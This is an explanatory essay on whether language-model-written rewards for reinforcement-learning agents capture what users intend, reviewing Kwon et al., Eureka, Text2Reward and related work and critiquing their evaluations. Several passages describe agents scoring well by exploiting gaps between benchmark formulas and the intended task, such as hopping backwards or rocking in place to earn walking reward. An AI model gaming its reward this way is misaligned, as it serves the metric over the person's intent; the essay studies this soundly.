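# Do human evaluations show that language-model rewards capture intent?

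## What these studies claim and what they would have to show

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated kitchen or a negotiation game, and receives a number, the reward, after each step or episode. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, so that the agent collects more reward over time. The reward is the only information the agent gets about what people want from it, so a badly chosen reward can produce an agent that is good at the wrong task.

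For many tasks, the obvious reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else, but an agent that starts by acting at random may never succeed. Practitioners therefore add partial credit for steps along the way and adjust it until the agent does what they want. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% reported designing their latest reward by trial and error.

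Several research groups have since used language models to produce rewards for agents. To argue that the resulting agents do what a person intended, some groups ask users to rate an agent, or ask outsiders to choose between videos of two agents. How much these judgements establish depends on what the study claims and how it links them to the reward.

### Two ways for a language model to supply the reward

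In the first method, the language model judges episodes. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the user described the desired behaviour, or gave a few examples of it, before training began. A small program turned each episode into text. GPT-3 then received a prompt with the task description, the user's description or examples, the episode text, and a question about whether the episode met the user's objective. Another small program converted the answer into 1 or 0, and the agent trained on that number.

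In the other method, the language model writes the reward as code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a simulated environment. GPT-4 writes a Python function that computes the reward from quantities in the simulator, such as the position of a fingertip. Eureka samples 16 of these functions, trains an agent on each, and scores the agents with a fixed formula. It then returns the best function to GPT-4 with a summary of that agent's training. It runs five such rounds.

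"Language-model reward" covers both language models that judge episodes and reward code, but the two go wrong differently. A language model can misjudge one episode and get the next one right, whereas reward code repeats its mistake every time, though a person can at least read the code. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, ask that such code compile, run and accurately reflect the original intent. A computer can check the first two requirements but can't directly check the third. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that code can be correct as a program and still miss the intended behaviour if the simulator's variables leave out something important about the task.

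### From intent to rating

Here, an intent is what a particular person, the intent-holder, wants the agent to do, including conditions she would insist on but did not state. She conveys the intent through a specification, which consists of words or examples. The language model turns the specification into a reward, which is used to train a policy. The researchers record one run of the policy, called a rollout, and a rater watches it and gives a verdict.

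Suppose the intent-holder tells a household robot to clear the table after dinner. She wants the dishes in the sink, unbroken, and the letter she is writing left where it is. Any of the five links can fail while the stage after it appears to work.

| Link | How it fails | What still looks fine |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to specification | She says "clear the table" and forgets to mention the letter. | A reward for a bare table fits her words exactly. |
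| Specification to reward | The code counts objects on the tabletop and ignores where they go. | Training succeeds: the robot sweeps the plates to the floor and the count falls to zero. |
| Reward to policy | The reward penalises breakage, but training stops at a policy that can grip only flat plates. | A run with only flat plates goes well. |
| Policy to rollout | The policy drops wineglasses, and the recorded run has none. | The rater sees a faultless run and rates it accurately. |
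| Rollout to rating | The robot chips a plate in the sink, outside the camera's view. | The ratings are high and the raters agree with one another. |

Errors in the instruction and the reward can also cancel out. Suppose she says "take everything off the table" although she wants the vase to stay. The language model writes a reward that covers only dishes, because that is what people usually mean after dinner. The vase stays, and she is satisfied because the reward was narrower than her overly broad instruction. If she gives the same order the next day because she wants to paint the table, the vase will stay again, even though she now wants it removed.

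Booth and colleagues found that whether a reward appears to work can depend on the test situation. They asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, to write a reward for a small grid game. Food lies in one corner and water in another, the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. When food and water lay in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with 47% when they lay in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, the best policy under that reward was to stay hungry and keep drinking, but a video from an adjacent-corner layout would have shown nothing wrong.

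The same game shows that a flawed reward can succeed because of the training settings. The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. The agent maximises the sum of γᵗ × rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t, so a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value at γ = 0.99 and about 11% at γ = 0.8. Booth and colleagues tested a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. This misdescribes the task, because a fed but thirsty agent is succeeding but still receives −1. Agents trained at γ = 0.8 still did well, with bounds of 86,653 and 101,922 on their average total score. At γ = 0.99 the bounds were 4,965 and 20,234. The experiment doesn't establish whether giving later rewards more weight exposed the flaw or simply made learning harder. Either way, someone who had watched only the agents trained at γ = 0.8 would have had little reason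 to doubt the reward.

An agent's good behaviour is weak evidence that its reward is good. In one of Kwon and colleagues' tests, the language model's labels averaged 61% accuracy while the agents trained on them averaged 88%, because an agent needed to learn only one of the acceptable outcomes. Zhang and colleagues point out that in robotics, better policy performance does not by itself show that a reward is faithful, since exploration, the policy's architecture, how episodes reset and the environment's dynamics also affect performance.

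### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues state their task formally, as a reward design problem with four parts:

- a world model M, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions and the rule by which actions change states;
- a space 𝓡 of candidate rewards;
- a learning algorithm A, which takes a reward R and returns the policy A(R) trained on it in M;
- a fitness function F, which gives any policy a single score.

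The aim is to find the reward R in 𝓡 for which F(A(R)) is highest. In Eureka, the language model receives a task description as a string and must return R as code.

Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced the framework in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) to study how evolution might equip an animal with rewards. Their fitness function, F, represented reproductive success, and they averaged it over a distribution of environments. They invented the food-and-water game and searched 3,240 rewards for the one that produced the highest fitness. Fitness counted only the steps without hunger, but the best reward also penalised thirst. It gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. The best reward for a given F therefore need not look like F. This means that comparing the text of a reward with the text of a request gives little evidence of whether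 the reward captures intent, so studies need to show this through the trained behaviour.

In Singh and colleagues' setting, F needs no defence because it defines what counts as doing well, but it does need one when it stands in for what a person wants. I(π) denotes how well a policy π fulfils that intent. A benchmark experiment shows that the policy trained on the language-model reward has a higher F than a policy trained on some other reward. The conclusion drawn is that it also has a higher I, which follows only if F and I rank the two policies the same way. But F is also a formula that somebody wrote to capture a goal, so the experiment tests whether the language-model reward captures the intent by assuming that F does.

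This matters more for some tasks than for others. For balancing a pole on a cart, Eureka's benchmark scores how long the pole stays up, and it is hard to imagine wanting much else. In another task, two robot hands must hold a kettle and a bucket and pour water from one into the other. F is 1 whenever the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, so a policy can get the full score without pouring anything. Eureka's search adds to the risk because it keeps the reward whose policy scores highest on F, and a policy can score very high by exploiting a gap between F and the intent.

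This way of working is defensible. The benchmark's designers supplied these formulas, so Ma and colleagues could not shape them to favour their own method, and anyone can recompute the scores. Ma and colleagues also concede that F "may not fully align with human intent", which is why they bring in human feedback. Kwon and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they constructed the users' "true" rewards for most of their experiments, and they added a pilot study with real users for the case where no such reward is available. Replacing F with a person's judgment is an improvement, but a rating is still a measurement. It depends on which question the rater is asked and which footage the rater is shown, so it can differ from the intent, as a formula can.

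### Three strengths of claim

The papers' claims differ considerably in strength. Kwon and colleagues conclude from their pilot that the method "can produce agents aligned with differently specified objectives". Ma and colleagues call Eureka a "universal" reward design algorithm. Evidence that fully supports the first claim might provide very little support for the second.

The most modest claim is that a language-model reward can capture an intent. One sound case is enough to support this claim, even if researchers had to search for it. Someone must have held the intent before training began, and that person, or someone who knows all their conditions, must check the behaviour against both the stated and unstated conditions. Retraining with other settings and testing in other layouts would help to rule out the possibility that errors happened to cancel out.

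A comparative claim is that language-model rewards capture intent more often than some alternative, the comparison condition. Supporting it requires a set of cases, the same tasks and amount of training in both conditions, and raters who do not know which agent is which. The meaning of a win depends largely on the comparison. Beating an agent trained to do the opposite shows that the specification had some effect on behaviour, while beating a reward that a competent person wrote for the same intent shows that the language model is a good substitute for that person. Even then, both rewards may fail to capture the intent. In Booth and colleagues' study, 53% of participants submitted rewards that did not encode the task in every layout, so a method could beat most of them and still often miss the intent.

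The most ambitious claim is that rewards capture intent reliably, for new people and new tasks. To support it, researchers have to specify which people and tasks they mean, sample from them, and test the method on intents that played no part in building it. They also have to report how often it fails, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. If ten out of ten independent cases succeed, the true failure rate could still be 25% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row. When failures are serious, a good average is not enough either, because a robot that clears the table well on most evenings but breaks the glasses on the others has not captured what its owner wants.

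### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists have standard terms for the ways a study can fail to support its conclusion. The "Validity" section of the textbook *Bit by Bit* takes these terms from Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), and they fit these experiments well.

- Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement measures the thing it is named after. If raters answer "which robot moves better?", their answers may reflect a taste for smooth motion and leave open whether either robot did what its owner asked.
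- Internal validity concerns whether the presumed cause produced the difference. If researchers try 80 candidate rewards from the language model and only one from a human expert, the extra search may explain the better agent.
- External validity concerns whether the result holds for other people, settings and tasks. A method that works for students who choose among negotiation styles may fail for an elderly man who wants help in his own kitchen.
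- Statistical-conclusion validity concerns whether the data support the stated size and certainty of an effect. Twenty people who watch the same two videos supply twenty opinions about one pair of rollouts, and a calculation that treats them as twenty tests of the method will overstate its certainty.

Meeting one of these requirements does not establish the others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about trials that test the effect of giving people access to AI. Evidence that a measure is valid does not show what caused a difference, or that another measure of the same construct would behave the same way. A measure that is valid in one condition may also mean something different in the other.

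That last caution matters when people rate agents. Suppose one robot clears the table slowly and another does it quickly. Raters have time to see where the slow robot puts each dish, so their scores may reflect how well it followed the owner's request. They may score the fast robot on how impressive it looks. The two averages would then measure different things on the same scale, and the difference between them would not show which robot's reward came closer to the owner's intent, however many raters took part.

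## Scoring against goals the authors wrote

Researchers can avoid the weaknesses of human ratings by writing a user's goal as a rule and having a computer count how often the trained agent follows it.

### Recovering a hidden rule

Kwon and colleagues ran three tests of this kind before their pilot study with users. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other player, here the agent, accepts or rejects the split, and if it is rejected, neither player gets anything. The researchers imagined five users. Two reject any offer below a fixed share, 30% for one and 60% for the other. Two others reject unfair offers below a fixed amount, $10 or $100. The fifth rejects everything except an equal split. The researchers gave GPT-3 either ten decisions marked as desirable or undesirable, or one marked decision with a short explanation, but not the rules themselves.

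The second test used matrix games such as Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose between two actions. Each of the four possible outcomes gives both players a payoff. This time GPT-3 received the name of a goal and no examples. The goals were the highest total payoff, equal payoffs, the highest payoff for the worse-off player (Rawlsian fairness), and Pareto-optimality, which means neither player can gain unless the other loses.

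In the third test, an agent called Alice bargained with a fixed partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls. Alice was "versatile" if she never made the same proposal twice and "stubborn" if she kept repeating one. She was "competitive" if she ended with more points than Bob and a "push-over" if she ended with fewer. For each style, GPT-3 saw three sample negotiations, each with a yes-or-no verdict and a short explanation.

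Kwon and colleagues measured how often GPT-3's labels agreed with the rule during training, and how often the trained agent then satisfied it. The baseline was GPT-3 with the goal left out of the prompt in the matrix games, and a small neural network trained on the same examples in the other two tests. The last column shows agents trained on the rule itself.

| Test | Labels, baseline | Labels, GPT-3 | Agents, baseline | Agents, GPT-3 | Agents, true rule |
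|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In the negotiation task, GPT-3's labels worked almost as well as the rule. This doesn't seem to be due to lucky wording, at least for the stubborn style. Labelling accuracy for that style was 0.97 with the original prompt. It averaged 0.91 when the researchers replaced "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" or "froward", and 0.93 with other sample negotiations. Changing or removing the explanations lowered it more, to 0.79, still well above the neural network's 0.58.

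The experiment shows that an explanation helps and that GPT-3 can use one, but not that GPT-3 learns more than the neural network from the same information. In the Ultimatum Game, the network did about as well as GPT-3 when both had ten examples, so the gap between them comes from the tests with one example. In those tests GPT-3 also had an explanation, which the network could not use because it took only non-textual inputs. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by about 32% on average. The network also had an advantage, because the researchers kept the version that scored best on the 50 test offers.

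Needing fewer examples is still a benefit. In the negotiation task, GPT-3 used three labelled examples, and the network needed hundreds more to match it. But Kwon and colleagues tested their method on goals they could define exactly, although they motivate it with goals that are hard to define. A user who can explain that she rejects offers below 30% could also give that sentence to a programmer, who could implement it in one line of code.

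### When labels and agents come apart

The game of Chicken shows why agents in the matrix games did so much better than the labels that trained them. In Kwon and colleagues' version, the payoffs to the two players are 2 and 2, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 0 and 0. The first three outcomes are Pareto-optimal. If GPT-3 identifies only the first, it misses two of the three correct answers. An agent rewarded only for that outcome will still choose it every time and score 100%, because it only has to pick one outcome. Agents scored 100% for total payoff and for equality, and 75% for the other two goals, for an average of 0.88.

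Chance also contributes to that figure. An agent picking at random in Chicken would reach a Pareto-optimal outcome three times out of four, and agents trained without any stated goal averaged 0.54 across the games. Only the rise from 0.54 to 0.88 can therefore be attributed to the goal in the prompt. Kwon and colleagues also tuned the wording of their prompt on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four games they then used in the evaluation.

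An agent can fail to learn the intended behavior even when its reward labels are mostly accurate. For the versatile style, the neural network labelled about as accurately as GPT-3 by answering "no" 96% of the time, which was usually right because most negotiations were not versatile. As a result, the agent almost never received a reward for versatile bargaining and did not learn it.

The rules themselves are a larger problem. Equal payoffs in Chicken include 0 and 0, the worst outcome for the two players together. An agent that always chose this outcome would get full marks for equality, though few people who ask for equality want it. Similarly, Alice counts as versatile if she makes one offer and then accepts whatever Bob proposes, because she has never repeated herself.

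Kwon and colleagues illustrate stubbornness with a working mother who is fighting for a livable wage and wants an agent that holds firm. By their definition, an agent succeeds even if it repeats one demand until the talks collapse. Their stubborn agents reached an agreement in 82% of negotiations, and without an agreement both sides get nothing. The mother would presumably count the other 18% as failures, even if the agent had never changed its demand. A newer language model would probably label stubbornness more accurately than GPT-3, but that would only bring the agent closer to the same definition.

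The best defence of these tests is that they let researchers count errors. The researchers based the rules on earlier work about how people bargain and divide money, and withheld the rules from GPT-3 in the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation. A method that could not recover such simple rules from examples would be unlikely to recover a vaguer wish, so the tests are a sensible first check. They examine the steps from specification to reward and from reward to policy, but not the step from a person's intent to the specification, because the researchers supplied both the intent and the specification.

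### Eureka on 29 public tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on goals they had not written. They took nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, and all 20 tasks from a collection for a pair of simulated robot hands. Each task came with a fitness function F and a reward written by researchers who had designed the task. Ma and colleagues trained some agents on Eureka's rewards and others on the designers' rewards, then compared the agents' scores on F.

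The abstract of the Eureka paper states that Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks". According to the results section, Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 hand tasks. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the 29, so the figure includes ties.

Ma and colleagues used F both to guide the search and to score the winning reward. They ran five searches of 80 candidates per task and reported the best, so Eureka's entry could be the best of 400 rewards. The experts presumably tried several versions before publishing one, but probably not hundreds. Ma and colleagues retrained with the final reward five times, so one lucky training run can't explain the result. But retraining wouldn't expose a reward that scores well because of a gap between F and the task, since the reward's formula stays the same.

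For every training run, Ma and colleagues reported the highest score that any saved version of the policy reached. They did this for both conditions, but a policy that peaks and then deteriorates is scored at its peak, while a user who keeps the final version gets the deteriorated policy.

The other choice concerns the reported average improvement of 52%. It rests on a normalised score:

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

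Here "Sparse" is the score of an agent trained directly on F. When the expert's reward is hardly better than F, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become very large. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited each task's score to the range from 0 to 3 before averaging. This stops a single task from dominating the average, but it also counts a task as zero when Eureka did worse than training directly on F. The 52% is hard to relate to anything a user would notice, such as how often the robot succeeds.

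The experiment is good evidence that a language model with a search procedure can find rewards that train agents to high scores on F. Other researchers had tuned the training settings to suit the expert rewards, and Ma and colleagues left those settings alone. The two collections appeared around or after the end of GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised much about them. Eureka's rewards also correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, so copying is unlikely to explain the high scores.

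Scores on F are weaker evidence that the agents did what the task descriptions asked. The published description of the bottle-cap task requires two hands to open a bottle without letting the cap fall. But the published formula sets F to 1 as soon as a distance exceeds 0.03, so a cap that drops to the floor can pass.

In three of the four door tasks, the description given to GPT-4 contradicts F. For DoorOpenInward, the description said that an open door had to be closed, but F is 1 when the door-handle distance is greater than 0.5, which presumably means that the door is open. The mismatch is reversed in the two tasks for closing doors. A reward that followed the description exactly would have failed all three tasks. Eureka could still succeed, because the description included the task's name and GPT-4 received the agent's score after each round. Success would then mean that the search had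 produced a reward that fit F despite the instruction.

### How good is the expert's reward?

Beating an expert's reward is impressive only if that reward is good. Ma and colleagues argue that the published rewards are expert-level because active researchers wrote them for tasks they had designed. But Booth and colleagues give reason to doubt this, since their 30 participants mostly wrote rewards that failed to encode a simple grid task.

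Part of the trouble was that the participants tended to judge how good each situation was and give it a matching reward. A learning algorithm adds rewards up over time, so many small rewards for a fairly good situation can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the participants had overfitted their reward, which means it suited their chosen algorithm or settings but did worse than some alternative across a wider range of them. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared 5,196 rewards for the same game by computer. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old one.

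The benchmark's training settings initially favoured the experts' rewards, but Eureka then chose its own rewards under those same settings and was tested only under them. A win shows only that Eureka's reward works better with one algorithm and one set of training choices. Retraining both rewards under settings that neither side had used would show whether the advantage comes from the reward itself.

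Published rewards may also be less polished than their publication suggests. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. The researchers behind eight of them explained how they had arrived at their reward, and all had adjusted it by hand until the agent drove satisfactorily. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. Stopping once the agent drives satisfactorily leaves room for further search to find a better reward.

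Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the experts' rewards left room for improvement. When Eureka started from the expert's reward, it improved on it in every task they tried, including those where the expert's reward was poor. They suspect that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them. If so, the published reward is fairly easy to beat for a search that can score candidates with F hundreds of times. A harder comparison would give a human expert the same number of training runs and the same scores after each round.

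### Whose reading of "walk"?

A fixed formula also treats one interpretation of an instruction as correct, even when others are reasonable. Suppose a language model writes a reward for the instruction "walk" and penalises speeds above 1 metre per second, a slow human pace. If the benchmark's formula gives more points for going faster, the agent will get a low score and the researchers will record a failure by the language model. Yet someone who wants the robot to accompany her through a hospital may prefer the slow agent, while a warehouse manager may prefer the fast one. No one in the experiment wants the robot to walk anywhere, so the researchers can't ask a user which speed was intended and accept the benchmark's interpretation by default.

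Benchmark formulas for walking can be wrong by almost anyone's standards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods that use a language model to write and revise rewards. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. Two of the study's authors watched the policies for walking and crawling and judged all nine unnatural. The team also programmed two policies by hand, and these earned comparable rewards even though one hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. This second check doesn't depend on the raters' taste, because a robot rocking in place is clearly not walking.

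The formulas did better on simpler tasks. The benchmark's score correlated with the two authors' ratings of task completion at 0.78 across Meta-World, where a robot arm does things such as press a button, but at 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The raters may account for part of that difference, since forward speed is hard to judge from a video of a flailing robot. But in some cases the formula was clearly at fault. One policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

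### Which goals get tested

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, chose the goals, instructions and expected behaviours themselves, whereas a benchmark's goals are chosen by other people. In their system, GPT-4 fills in a template describing the robot's motion, then translates the description into settings for reward terms that the researchers wrote in advance. A planner uses this reward to work out the robot's movements as it goes along, so there is no trained policy. The researchers designed nine tasks for a four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a hand, and report that the system reliably handled 90% of them. A system that combined ready-made movements handled 50%, but the researchers had chosen those movements too.

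The success conditions are clear and mostly reasonable. For example, "Lift the object to 0.5 m" counts as a success if the object stays above 0.4 metres for one second. But the instructions sometimes seem to have been written to fit the measurement. Yu and colleagues based some tasks on dog commands such as "sit", but their full instruction is to sit low to the ground with the torso flat, which for a dog would be lying down. The robot passes if its centre of mass drops while its body stays level.

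Choosing tasks in this way favours certain kinds of goal, including those with familiar names. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their system would struggle with a request such as "walk gracefully", which is hard to spell out in language. Kwon and colleagues found signs that familiarity helps even when a goal is well defined. When they shuffled the payoffs of the well-known games, labelling accuracy fell for most goals, and they suspect that the usual versions were in GPT-3's training data.

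A goal must also be measurable with the variables the simulator provides. It is easy to check whether a drawer is open, but much harder to check whether the robot opened it in a way that would not alarm someone nearby. People often leave conditions like the second unstated, so the tests tend to omit the part of intent that is hardest to capture.

Finally, researchers tend to choose goals that an agent can learn. A benchmark task usually comes with a reward and training settings that already work to some extent, and a task that no one can solve is less likely to become a benchmark. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues tried a task that had no expert reward to compare against. They had Eureka write a reward for turning a pen to random orientations, then trained the same agent further until it could spin the pen many times in a row. Even so, pen spinning has a familiar name, and a simulator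 can easily measure the pen's orientation.

Because of this selection, a success rate on the chosen tasks is weak evidence of success on requests in general. Suppose goals like those of Yu and colleagues make up half of what people would ask a robot to do. With a 90% success rate on that half, the overall rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95%, depending on the untested half. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not narrow this range.

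Eureka's 29 tasks also carry less information than 29 independent tasks would. Twenty of them use the same pair of hands, and several are variations on throwing and catching an object. Such tasks are likely to succeed or fail together. Even if the 29 tasks were a random sample, the usual 95% interval around 24 successes would run from about 65% to 92%.

Most later work keeps Eureka's design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists 12 methods, including Eureka, that revise rewards using feedback from trained agents. In the versions it implements, eight rank candidate rewards by the benchmark's score, and a ninth includes the score in the language model's input. One exception is RDA, a 2026 method that uses a model that can interpret images to rate how fully the agent completed the task, based on frames from each rollout. RDA uses the benchmark's formula only for the final test,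 so the search can't directly exploit gaps in the formula.

This separation need not reduce performance much. In the same study, the researchers built a new method on RDA that never uses the benchmark's score during a search, and it outranked all but one of the published methods that do. They had used benchmark scores on four tasks to choose the method's components, but the ranking held when they excluded those tasks. The goals and the formulas still came from the benchmarks' designers.

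*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) moves further from author-written goals. It proposes a measure of how well a reward agrees with a particular person, the stakeholder. She states which patterns of behaviour she prefers to which others, and the measure compares her preferences with those the reward implies. This tests the reward against a person's preferences instead of a formula, but the measure becomes unreliable if the preferences she states are not the ones she holds.

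## Authors judging their own agents

Some behaviours have no published scoring formula. Researchers testing a language model on such a behaviour can watch the trained agent and decide for themselves whether it succeeded. In that case, the same people choose the goal, write the instruction and judge the result.

### Six movement tasks

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a short instruction and a compact Python description of a robot and its surroundings. GPT-4 wrote reward code, and the researchers trained an agent on it. A user can watch the trained agent and comment in plain language, and GPT-4 then revises the code. Eureka instead generates many rewards and keeps the one with the best score.

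Most of the tests involved robot arms, and in those tests the simulator counted the successes. On 13 of 17 tasks, GPT-4's rewards roughly matched or beat the benchmarks' expert-written rewards in success rate and learning speed. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, using settings they had tuned for the expert rewards.

They devised the other six tasks for two simulated robots: Hopper, which has one leg and moves in a vertical plane, and Ant, which has four legs. They recorded 100 rollouts for each task, watched the videos and agreed among themselves which ones had succeeded.

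| Instruction | Successes in 100 rollouts | What the instruction leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: move forward | 100 | Gait and speed |
| Hopper: front flip, going forward | 99 | Whether it must land on its foot |
| Hopper: back flip | 100 | Whether it must land on its foot |
| Ant: move forward | 94 | Gait and speed |
| Ant: lie down | 98 | Which side faces up |
| Ant: stay in place and wave the right front leg | 95 | How far and how fast the leg moves |

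Xie and colleagues give no success criterion beyond these instructions. They don't report how many of them judged the videos, or how often those judges disagreed at first. In the preprint, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave the same six rates but attributed the verdicts to "a human annotator". They don't explain the change in either version. The annotator may have been one of the authors, or the authors may have later checked the verdicts and kept them all.

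### The ant that lay the wrong way up

The paper uses the lie-down task again to show how feedback helps. After training, the ant lay the wrong way up. The authors, who supplied all the user feedback in these experiments, commented, "The Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up." Read literally, the two halves of that comment describe the same posture, so even the correction was ambiguous. GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the new agent lay as the authors wanted.

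The 98% success rate and the ant that lay the wrong way up both come from training without feedback. Xie and colleagues do not say whether the same policy produced both. If it did, they accepted the posture when they counted successes but rejected it when they acted as the user. The 98% would then measure how often the ant got down on the ground, and the success rate by the user's standard could be close to zero.

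If they were different policies, the same instruction led to an unwanted posture at least once, and the 98% comes from another attempt that may have turned out better. Xie and colleagues do not report how many attempts went each way, so it is unclear how often the method gets the posture right. The rejected ant could also have been one of the two failures in 100. But they present it as the outcome of training, and rewriting the reward would be an odd response to a rare failure.

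The published reward code makes the mistake easy to understand. It amounts to

R = −z − 0.1 × (v_x² + v_y² + v_z²) − 0.01 × Σ aᵢ²

where z is the height of the torso, the v terms are its velocity in three directions, and aᵢ is the torque applied at joint i. An ant on its back gets the same reward as an ant on its belly if its torso is equally low and still and its joints work equally hard. The reward therefore leaves the choice of side to the robot's mechanics and the course of training. If the ant ends up the right way, the user is satisfied with a reward that doesn't contain her condition.

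### How a loose criterion produces success

Suppose half of all training runs leave the ant on its back and the other half leave it on its belly. The method succeeds half the time if the ant must lie on its belly, but every time if its torso only has to rest on the ground. The looser criterion is right for someone who doesn't mind which side faces up, but the user in this experiment did mind.

Judges who don't write down their criterion beforehand can adopt the looser one without noticing. They see an ant on its back, ask themselves whether it is lying down, and reasonably answer yes. They would have said the same of an ant on its belly, so their verdict doesn't show whether the reward captured the user's preference between the two postures. The user could prevent this by writing the criterion before training.

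Xie and colleagues applied a similarly loose standard when they checked reward code for robot-arm tasks. They read 100 functions that GPT-4 had written without an example and 100 that it had written with one, and classed 87% and 90% as correct, respectively. All four of their error categories are programming errors, such as referring to a variable that doesn't exist. They counted a function as correct if it ran without error, so the lie-down reward would have passed.

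Another problem is that the authors commented as experts. They argue that people with no knowledge of programming or reinforcement learning could give such feedback, and they let the "user" see only the videos and a graph of training progress. But in a task where a robot arm stacks one cube on another, they asked GPT-4 to write a "denser reward", a technical term for a reward that gives credit at more steps along the way. In another comment, they told the robot to release the cube after stacking it, which the original instruction had already required.

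After two rounds of such comments, the success rate on the stacking task rose from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started with an example reward from another task. The improvement was smaller without one. This is good evidence that specialists can repair a reward without editing the code, but it reveals little about whether an ordinary user could convey a wish that the instruction had left out.

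### What 100 rollouts measure

A large number of rollouts can make a small experiment look bigger than it is. Suppose researchers have GPT-4 write m rewards for one instruction, train a policy on each, and record k rollouts of every policy. The variance of the average success rate, which measures its uncertainty, is

σ_B² / m + σ_W² / (m × k)

Here σ_B² is the variance in success rates between policies, and σ_W² is the average variance between rollouts of the same policy. Recording more rollouts reduces only the second term. If half of the policies always lie the right way up and the other half never do, σ_W² is zero and σ_B² is 0.25. With a single policy, the standard error is then 50 percentage points, however many rollouts the researchers record. They will report either 0% or 100%, although the method's true rate is 50%.

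Xie and colleagues don't say how many training runs they did for the movement tasks, so each success rate appears to describe one policy. A result of 98 successes in 100 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to nearly 100% for that policy's success rate. This rules out the possibility that the researchers filmed one lucky attempt by an unreliable agent.

As evidence about the method, though, the 600 rollouts provide only six cases, one per task. Even if the six tasks were a random sample of what people might ask for, six successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. If lying down counts as a failure, the limit rises to 58%. The authors devised the tasks themselves rather than sampling them at random, and do not say whether they tried others and left them out.

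A second training run for the back flip might have gone differently because of how GPT-4 wrote the reward. The code rewards fast rotation at Hopper's foot joint, in either direction, with a comment that this rotation means a flip is happening. But Hopper can also produce this rotation by waggling its foot while standing up. No term in the code specifies which way the body should turn.

The agent still did a back flip in all 100 rollouts, so the robot's mechanics or the course of training presumably made up for what the reward left out. Agents in the matrix games similarly did better than the labels used to train them.

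### Evidence on unblinded judges

The authors knew what each agent was supposed to do and had an interest in its success. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) measured how much such knowledge can affect a verdict in medicine, using 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Only the unblinded assessors knew which treatment a patient had received.

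The researchers calculated an odds ratio for each kind of assessor, which is the odds of failure among treated patients divided by the odds among control patients. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), an exaggeration of 36%. This multiple was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, although the trend with subjectivity was not statistically significant.

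This bias arose even though blinded and unblinded assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients. Changing the verdict on a median of 3% would have removed it. Agreement among the Text2Reward authors is therefore little evidence that their judgments were unbiased, especially as they all had the same knowledge and the same interest in the outcome.

Studies that compare different trials have found less bias from lack of blinding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, combined subjective and objective outcomes and found no average difference between trials with and without blinded assessors (ratio 1.01, interval 0.90 to 1.13). *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) found no such difference in drug side effects, even when the outcomes were subjective. But trials differ in many ways besides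 blinding, whereas Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded assessments within the same trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) rated the evidence for bias in yes-or-no outcomes as moderately certain when it came from comparisons within trials, but of low certainty when it came from comparisons between them.

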